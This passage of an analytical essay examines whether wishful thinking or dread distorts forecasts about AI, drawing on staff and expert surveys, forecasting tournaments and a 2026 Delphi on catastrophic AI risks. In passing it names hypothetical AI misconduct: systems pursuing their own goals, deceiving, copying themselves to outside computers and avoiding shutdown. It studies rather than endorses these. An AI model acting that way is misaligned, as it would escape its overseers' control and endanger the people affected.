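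The 91 and 39 percent are shares of people, not probabilities, which can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose that people say they expect the discovery if they give it more than a 50 percent chance, and that probabilities within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Average probabilities of 70 percent among staff and 46 percent among the public would then produce the survey's result. A 52-point gap in shares could thus come from a 24-point gap in average probability.

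Even this smaller gap doesn't tell us who is biased. Let $E$ be the probability that a group's evidence supports, and $W$ the number of points its wishes add or subtract. With $s$ for staff and $p$ for the public, the difference between the average answers is

$$(E_s - E_p) + (W_s - W_p)$$

The survey's 24-point gap between staff and the public could arise in several ways. Staff may know more about what is coming, in which case the whole gap could reflect a difference in evidence. If both groups' evidence supports 46 percent, staff are 24 points too optimistic. If it supports 70 percent, the public is 24 points too pessimistic, perhaps because many people dislike the idea of such powerful AI. If it supports 58 percent, staff are 12 points too optimistic and the public is 12 points too pessimistic.

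Staff and US adults largely agreed on what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey. They differed more on how much time it saves. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of staff but only 26 percent of US adults said that a task well suited to AI took a quarter of the time or less. When the researchers entered everyone's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for US adults. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to this difference.

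Anthropic's staff may really save more time, since they know the tools well and write a lot of software. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In another survey, by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, respondents estimated on average that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026 and would make it 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are. An early look at what respondents had published also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, their growth forecasts will be too high even without wishful thinking.

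In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This is weak evidence against simple wishful thinking, which would lead people to expect the discoveries without the job losses.

Better evidence would come from comparing employees who have the same access to AI models but different stakes in the company, such as those with and without shares. If employees with shares expected larger benefits, knowledge of the models would not easily explain the difference.

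### Wanting AI, but not too soon

Arrival dates are harder to interpret than benefits, because a person may want advanced AI but fear it will arrive too early. Anthropic interviewed tens of thousands of its users for *What 81,000 people want from AI* and found that hope and alarm tended to coexist in the same person. A panelist who feels both might rate human-level AI 3 out of 5 for desirability, even though she cares strongly about when it arrives.

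Suppose her wishes pull her forecast towards the date she would prefer. If the evidence supports year $T$, she would prefer year $T^*$, and the pull has strength $w$, her answer is

$$T + w(T^* - T)$$

Suppose a forecaster would like human-level AI to arrive in 2045, when governments have had time to prepare, and the weight $w$ on her preferred date is 0.2. Her preference can make her forecast either too late or too early. If the evidence supports 2035, she will answer 2037, and if it supports 2060, she will answer 2057.

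Dread could lead a panelist to forecast an earlier arrival of AI, the opposite of what desirability bias predicts. She may name an early date because she wants others to prepare, or because the danger is so vivid to her. A company founder may also exaggerate how soon AI will arrive in order to attract investors, and a safety researcher may do the same to attract grants.

Experts sometimes expect an early date that they don't want. Ojanen and colleagues' panel thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments, and strongly disliked the prospect. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave a 40 percent chance that someone would create one by 2040. Yet opinion was mixed on whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would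 be good or bad, and leaned slightly towards good.

A desirability question about AI should ask about timing. A team could ask each panelist which year she would prefer AI to arrive, with "never" as an option, and then check whether panelists who prefer later dates also forecast later ones.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether, as people sometimes joke, futurists expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they die, so that they can benefit from it. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and compared the dates with estimates of how long the forecasters would live. The predicted dates did not cluster near the end of the forecasters' lives. Over a third put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

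The results don't support the idea that forecasters choose dates mainly out of a wish to see AI for themselves. If they did, a 60-year-old who expects to live to 85 would have far more reason to name an early date than a 30-year-old with the same life expectancy. Other wishes could still influence the forecasts. A date 20 years away is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to check soon. The sample may also overrepresent people with striking predictions, since they have more reason to publish.

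### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Forecast dates can depend heavily on the question, as the largest survey of AI researchers shows. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that respondents gave an even chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. They gave the same odds for the full automation of every occupation by 2116.

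Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a later date for machines being able to do every occupation than for machines being able to do every task better than people. PYMNTS, a business news site, attributes the gap to a lag between technical feasibility and social change, but both questions were about when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them. Because occupations consist of tasks, a machine that does every task better than people could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

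The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, so both groups should have had similar hopes and fears about AI, and these alone can't explain the 69-year difference. The wording may still have prompted different feelings, since "every task" suggests a capable machine, while "every occupation" suggests that everyone loses their job. If respondents disliked the second idea more, wishful thinking would have led them to forecast a later date for it. The occupation question may also have made them picture particular jobs, such as nurse or judge, and think of obstacles that the more general question didn't bring to mind. Without desirability ratings for both wordings, we can't separate these explanations.

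The survey also found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. This doesn't show whether they wanted it to arrive soon. Even if it did, correcting for desirability by five or ten years would make little difference when a change in the question's wording can move the forecast arrival date by 69 years.

### Milestones that came early

Some AI forecasts are now old enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was mainly about catastrophes but included questions about progress in AI. Its participants were 80 experts on AI and other risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a US government tournament.

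Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either experts or superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The process resembled a Delphi, but teammates argued with each other directly, and the organisers offered prizes for good forecasts.

Four of the questions had clear answers by the summer of 2025. Three were about how well AI would score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In its 2025 review, the Institute reported that the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median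 superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

Unlike the British technology Delphi, whose dates proved too early, these forecasts were too late. This counts against the claim that people who forecast AI are generally too optimistic about how fast it will improve. It is weaker evidence about whether desire biased their forecasts. Suppose an expert forecasts 2030 for a milestone that arrives in 2025. She may have moved her date seven years later because she underestimated how much money companies would spend on computing power, and two years earlier because she was excited about AI. Her wishful thinking would then have made the forecast more accurate, reducing its error from seven years to five.

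The result could also reflect bias in the other direction. If many participants feared rapid progress, wishful thinking would have made their dates too late. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, which might mean that they knew more, wanted progress more, or both. A more accurate group can still have a preference, as Roosevelt's supporters did in 1932.

Four questions are also a small sample, especially because the same improvements in language models influenced all of them. They concern AI's capabilities rather than its benefits to people, and a system can win a gold medal in mathematics years before hospitals use it to treat anyone. Forecasts of medical or economic benefits could therefore be too optimistic even though forecasts of test scores were too cautious.

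### Newer forecasts and moving dates

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 277 expert respondents in one LEAP report included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks. They estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by various dates. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize. The Institute will need results from many different questions, not just this one, to judge whether the panel is generally too cautious.

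The panel does not seem uniformly enthusiastic. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 28 percent chance of "slow" progress by 2030 and a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. One commenter argued that this summary misreported the answers.

Some forecast dates have moved earlier. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2061. The comparable year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Caviola and Saad report that the median date for the first general AI system on the public forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

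A forecaster who uses all her evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next, because she would already have made that revision. Large revisions in the same direction therefore suggest either that the older dates were too late or that progress surprised even well-informed people. Excitement about new products could also have brought dates forward, so the newer dates may reflect wishful thinking. Only later outcomes can show whether forecasters have now moved their dates too far.

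### Who joins a panel, and what they expect of their peers

Caviola and Saad recruited participants for their survey on digital minds, a small field, through groups that study the subject, academic networks and AI organisations, and by writing to people who had published relevant work. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, 7 professional forecasters and 4 people without specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that it probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important.

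In a larger survey, reported by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues in 2025, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 percent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034. The smaller group's medians were 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040, which implies about 28 percent by 2034. Unlike the larger survey, the smaller one included brain simulations and counted only systems with roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The figures are still similar, so this rough comparison gives no sign that recruitment made a large difference to the forecast.

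The differences were much larger within the smaller group. Caviola and Saad also asked participants to predict the median answer of others with the same kind of expertise.

| Group | Median probability of digital minds by 2040 | What members expected the median to be, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 35% | 33% |
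| No specific expertise | 31.5% | 32% |
| Professional forecasters | 15% | 30% |

The AI experts underestimated their peers' median by 18 points. This differs from the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. Caviola and Saad suggest that participants may have thought they had special insight, or that people in the field hesitate to voice short timelines. Participants may also have overlooked that people with short timelines were more likely to take part.

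In a Delphi, such misjudgements of colleagues' views could change the effect of feedback. Suppose an AI expert thinks 60 percent is right but answers 50 because she believes her colleagues would say 32 and doesn't want to seem extreme. When the first round shows a median of 50, she may feel free to answer 60. The panel's estimate would rise although nobody had learned anything new about digital minds. The forecasters, who expected a median of 30 percent and would see 15, might lower their estimates. Organisers could detect this by asking panelists to predict the group's answer before showing it.

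The professional forecasters' low median does not prove that the other groups were wishful. There were only seven professional forecasters, and they may have known less about theories of consciousness. We also cannot assume that the digital minds researchers wanted digital minds, since some people study the subject because they fear that companies will create and mistreat them.

### Language models as panelists

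Some researchers have begun to replace the experts with AI. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a Delphi on the future of generative AI in which GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote all the answers. The researchers gave each simulated expert a random nationality, education and field of work. The same model also summarised the answers and wrote new questions over five rounds. Simulated experts don't get tired or drop out, and the researchers considered the bandwagon effect negligible because there are no strong personalities to follow.

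The study cites Ecken and colleagues on the biases of human experts and acknowledges that language models have biases too. A language model can reproduce desirability bias without having desires, because it learns from text that people wrote, including company announcements, hopeful research proposals and alarming news stories. If those texts overstate the likelihood of desirable technologies, the model's forecasts may do the same. Developers also train models to give answers that people like, which could favour a hopeful tone. Instructing a model to answer as the founder of an AI company may add the optimism that such founders express in the training data.

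If one model simulates the whole panel, the simulated experts will share any error in its forecasts, and adding more of them can't remove it. Giving the experts different nationalities and job titles may vary their arguments without changing the source of the error. Using models from several companies might help, but those models are trained on much of the same text.

Desirability bias is easier to test in language models than in human panelists, because a team can start each run of a model afresh, while a panelist who reads two versions of a projection remembers the first. A team could write two projections about an imaginary drug, with identical evidence about its chances of approval. Approval would save thousands of lives in the first version and let a dangerous product onto the market in the second. If the model gives approval a higher probability in the first version across many runs,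 the difference shows how far desirability alone moves its answers.

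## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

People want the benefits of AI to different degrees, but almost nobody wants AI to kill a million people. If desirability bias makes panelists give lower probabilities to events they don't want, it should lower their estimates most for catastrophes, and do so for nearly every panelist. However, fear of a catastrophe could raise these estimates.

### A Delphi on 24 risks

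The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a Delphi on AI risks in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

The researchers invited 826 people they had found through conferences, publications and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panelists came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

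The panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Between rounds, panelists saw how the group's answers were distributed and read each other's reasons. They rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one.

For each risk, panelists divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 15 points on "catastrophic" meant giving catastrophe a 15 percent chance. Panelists did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective measures.

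Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 percent for five risks and was at least 5 percent for all 24.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapon design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
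| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues report these estimates without comparing them with the first round, so readers can't see whether feedback raised or lowered them. Some panelists revised their answers, including one who rated competition as more dangerous after reading the others' comments. Another kept an earlier judgement that environmental harm would stay limited in well-run companies. The survey showed panelists their previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so an analyst could compare the rounds.

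### What the percentages mean

A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to democracy, privacy or other things people value. MIT FutureTech told panelists to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A wave of fraud that cost $100 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. One panelist doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years, and so could expect a catastrophe without expecting mass deaths.

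The 18 risks overlap. If they were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85 percent. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the figure for the most probable risk. The MIT Sloan press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the figures.

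The figures are also means, which a minority of high answers can pull upward. If 32 of 40 panelists give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and eight give it 70 percent, the mean is 22 percent but the median is 10. The actual answers were probably skewed in a similar way. About 120 panelists claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and the 95 percent interval for their mean runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. If all of them rated this risk, their answers had a standard deviation of more than 25 points, so most of them probably gave less than the mean. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

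Little criticism of these probabilities has been published. The most direct is Vasco Grilo's comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the forum post in which Slattery (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced the results. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, panelists might be attributing dangers to AI that exist anyway, only because AI is becoming part of everything. No reply appears beneath the question.

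Some of the panelists' comments support Grilo's suspicion. One justified a high estimate for the loss of a shared sense of reality by citing the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements over COVID-19, most of which would exist without AI. Another asked whether to count all the harm in which AI played a part or only the harm that AI added.

A team could test Grilo's idea by asking a random half of the panel about catastrophic cyberattacks involving AI, and the other half about catastrophic cyberattacks of any kind. The second probability can't be lower than the first. But if the first group gave 21 percent and the second 15, the mention of AI would have raised the estimate.

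### What the survey recorded about its panelists

Saeri and colleagues asked every panelist to name the three risks that concerned them most, but not how desirable they found each outcome or how worried they had been about AI before the study. An analyst could check whether panelists who named cyberattacks also gave them a higher chance of causing a catastrophe. But panelists may be concerned about cyberattacks because they have concluded that they are likely, so their answers can't replace a measure of earlier worry.

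Of the 227 survey respondents who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at companies developing the most advanced AI. The paper does not compare these groups' estimates.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that panelists may worry most about the risks they specialise in. They also note that their panelists were not trained forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In their defence, they say the averages are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is a weak check, because 2 percent and 20 percent would both pass it. The platform question they cite also used a different threshold: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

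### Wishful underestimation

Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet most of the conditions under which people's wishes affected their judgement in laboratory experiments. In the Delphis that Ecken and colleagues analysed, panelists gave lower probabilities to developments they did not want. A panel could therefore underestimate the probability of a catastrophe even if all its members were honest and well informed.

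The possible size of this error depends on the starting estimate. A wish strong enough to raise a probability from 40 to 55 percent multiplies the odds by 1.83, so an equally strong wish to avoid a catastrophe would divide its odds by 1.83. Without that wish, a panel that says 21.5 percent would have said about 33 percent, a difference of more than 11 points. A panel that says 0.12 percent would have said 0.22 percent, a difference of a tenth of a point.

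The 272 experts' forecasts could still be too hopeful, even though they gave most of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Like the Finnish drug experts, they were willing to expect things they didn't want, but even an estimate of 21.5 percent would be too hopeful if the evidence supported 30 percent.

### Overestimation through dread

A panelist may add a safety margin to her estimate because underestimating the risk could lead to deaths, while overestimating it might only lead to unnecessary rules. In the laboratory, people gave higher estimates for more severe events when they could control the event. Experts on AI policy may feel they have some control over AI catastrophes, especially in a study meant to guide policy. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, called the study's results "a call to arms" in the press release.

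However, the experiments on dread give little reason to expect a large effect. Panelists also lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half when they assumed modest countermeasures, which people too frightened to think about probabilities would be less likely to do. They could still have added a safety margin to both estimates.

### Panelists who were already worried

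People who think AI might cause a catastrophe have more reason to study its risks, join a panel about them and spend hours on three questionnaires. Suppose half of the 826 people invited would have put the probability of a catastrophe at 25 percent and the other half at 5 percent. If 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second replied, the overall response rate would be 20 percent, as in the actual study, but the panel's average forecast would be 20 percent, compared with 15 percent for everyone invited. The self-nomination form could have widened the gap between the two averages.

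The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This fits recruitment bias, since worried people may be more likely to read about safety. It also fits the best reply to that charge, which is that learning about safety makes people worried. If that reply is right, excluding worried experts from a forecast would exclude people who have good reason to worry.

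A panel of ordinary AI researchers would not be neutral either, because people who think AI is likely to end in disaster may choose not to build it. A better approach is to ask everyone for their views before the study and find out what changed those views. Researchers could also follow a group of students from before they chose a field. If those who later specialised in AI safety were already more worried than their classmates, selection would explain part of the gap. If they became worried only after studying the subject, learning would be a better explanation, although new colleagues could also have influenced them.

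Saeri and colleagues could check for part of this bias in their existing data by comparing the panelists they invited with those who nominated themselves. They suggest reweighting future samples to represent different groups better. Reweighting would help with groups they can count, such as employers or regions, but they can't reweight by how worried panelists were beforehand unless they measure it.

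### Interests in a low or high estimate

Companies that sell AI have a reason to play down its dangers, since alarming forecasts may lead to regulation. But the nine panelists from leading AI companies can't have lowered the Delphi's averages much. If all nine had answered 20 points too low, the average of the 227 panelists would have fallen by only 0.8 points. Other panelists may have depended on those companies for grants or future jobs, but the survey did not record such ties.

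Critics of the industry more often accuse it of exaggerating. The science writer Philip Ball argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, 2026). In another essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that executives get rich while talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. A product that could destroy the world also sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors.

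This argument explains executives' public statements better than it explains the Delphi. Few panelists worked for those companies, and the panel assigned the main responsibility for most of the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, which a panel that wanted to help the industry would probably not have done. Some of those who warn of extinction have also given up their stake. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with such a warning, and prominent AI researchers backed it, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). One of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

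Researchers who specialise in AI risk have a career interest in others taking the danger seriously, because their grants and the attention they get may depend on it. Many of the Delphi paper's 188 authors were also panelists, and striking results would bring their paper more readers. But many people chose this work because they already believed the danger was real, so a link between their jobs and their estimates doesn't show that the jobs changed the estimates. MIT Sloan says that anonymous collection and averaging limited the influence of individual interests, but these methods do little about an interest that most of the panel shares.

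### Why the usual correction fails

Ecken and colleagues' kind of correction needs panelists who want an outcome to different degrees. Suppose 120 panelists judge whether AI will cause more than a million deaths by 2030, and all of them rate its desirability 1 out of 5. Their average probability is 21.5 percent. In the straight-line model from the section on corrections, where 3 is neutral, this tells the analyst only that

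$$21.5 = a + b(1 - 3) = a - 2b$$

One equation is not enough to determine both $a$, the forecast of a neutral panel, and $b$, the number of points each step of desirability adds to the forecast. Three different cases fit the data exactly. If each step adds 5 points, $a$ is 31.5 percent. If desirability has no effect, $a$ is 21.5 percent. If dread raises the forecast by 5 points for each step below neutral, $b$ is −5 and $a$ is 11.5 percent.

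One dissenter would make matters worse. If 119 panelists choose 1 and one person chooses 2, the software will produce a slope that depends entirely on how that person's forecast differs from everyone else's. A joke or a misread question could change the corrected forecast by dozens of points.

The analyst could use a slope estimated from other projections, as she might for webcam monitoring in the mobile-work study, but this assumes that desirability affects forecasts of mass death in the same way. Wishes may influence forecasts more than dread does for ordinary projections, while the reverse may be true for catastrophes. The borrowed slope could therefore have the wrong sign, in which case the correction would increase the error.

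### The gap on extinction

Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely between groups of forecasters. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent, according to the tournament's 2023 report. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Participants had typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result.

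These figures do not contradict the much higher ones from the 2026 Delphi, because extinction is far worse than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as one.

Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) brought together 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts for eight weeks in 2023 to find out why the two groups disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the groups read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

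| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

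Misunderstanding did not explain much of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Short-term expectations did not explain much either. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow the gap between two typical participants only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

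The groups differed more in how they thought about the distant future. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that long theoretical arguments are a good guide to the future. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of many others. They also expected AI to surpass humans sooner, to develop dangerous goals more often and to be able to kill everyone more easily.

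### Whether wishes or fears explain the gap

Both groups presumably dreaded extinction, so a difference in desirability can't easily explain why the concerned group forecast 20 percent and the sceptics 0.12 percent. For desirability bias to explain the gap, wishful thinking would have to be much stronger among the sceptics, or dread much stronger among the concerned.

Desirability bias would have to be enormous to explain the gap between a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the sceptics' 0.12 percent. The odds for 20 percent are about 208 times the odds for 0.12 percent, and a bias that divides the odds by 1.83 would lower 20 percent only to 12. Small biases can build up when a forecast depends on a chain of events, but even then a bias of this size would not close the gap. Suppose catastrophe requires six events, each with a 76.5 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened, which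 makes the overall chance 20 percent. If the same bias divides the odds at every step, each chance falls to 64 percent and the overall chance to about 7 percent, still nearly 60 times the sceptics' figure.

Even the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a severe fall in humanity's population or well-being. Desirability bias could still have led them to expect the danger only after their own and their children's lifetimes. But their belief that change is slow would lead to the same forecast, and they appear to have applied that belief to more than AI.

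The way experts were selected explains part of the gap more directly. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed. They found the concerned experts through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk. The 20 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. The tournament, whose organisers had not chosen experts for their concern about AI, produced a figure of 3 percent.

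Social influence may matter too. Both groups thought that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take trusted peers changing their minds as a sign of new evidence, though people might also want to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible cause of the disagreement but did not test for it.

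*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, likewise concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and predictions and less about morals. These disagreements could still involve wishful thinking, because a person who dreads extinction may express her hope as a causal belief, for example that engineers will always be able to switch off a dangerous system.

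The gap between the forecasts may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic saw no reason why the policy response should differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity. Removing a moderate bias from either forecast would not change the advice of someone with this view.

### Other ways to look for bias

People agree that a catastrophe would be terrible, but they disagree about whether to keep developing advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. An analyst could compare their forecasts of catastrophe with those of researchers who want to continue, but a high estimate is itself a good reason to want a slowdown. A better comparison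 would use an attitude that panelists formed before they had thought about AI risk, such as how much they liked new technology as students, though few people could recall this accurately.

A team could also break the forecast into parts on which panelists' wishes differ. For example, whether governments will regulate AI strictly by 2030 affects the chance of catastrophe. Some panelists would welcome strict rules and others would hate them, so desirability ratings would vary and the usual correction could work for this part. It may also work for the question of whether AI will displace humans as the main force in the world, since Rosenberg and colleagues note that not all their participants would necessarily consider that bad. But correcting these parts would not remove any bias in forecasts of extinction itself.

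A survey could measure panelists' financial stakes more easily than their hopes, by asking whether they own shares in AI companies or receive grants for safety research. An experiment could go further and vary the stated consequences of the same event. For example, panelists could estimate the probability that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2030. A random half would read that the copies would be easy to delete, and the other half that they could disable hospitals across a continent. If the second half gives a higher probability, dread is the more likely cause of the difference, and if it gives a lower one, wishful thinking is. The researchers would have to make sure that the second description doesn't also suggest a more capable system.

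It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payment if it happened. The tournament's organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. This encourages participants to take other views seriously, but if all the forecasters share a wish or fear that biases their forecasts, it also rewards them for reproducing that bias.

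Questions about the next few years avoid that problem because their answers can be checked against what happens. The Delphi's own forecasts run only to 2030, but the business-as-usual figures will be hard to score. They assume no additional measures against AI risks, so if governments act and no catastrophe follows, the panel may have been too pessimistic or the measures may have worked. The lower levels of harm offer more evidence because losses of a few million dollars are common enough to count.

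Most of the questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study will be answerable by 2030. If the concerned group has by then repeatedly predicted dangerous abilities that did not appear, dread or selection will become a more plausible explanation for its 20 percent forecast. If the sceptics have repeatedly been surprised, wishful thinking will become a more plausible explanation for their forecast, but so will a habit of expecting slow change. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record on questions about 2030 should increase confidence in a forecast for 2100.
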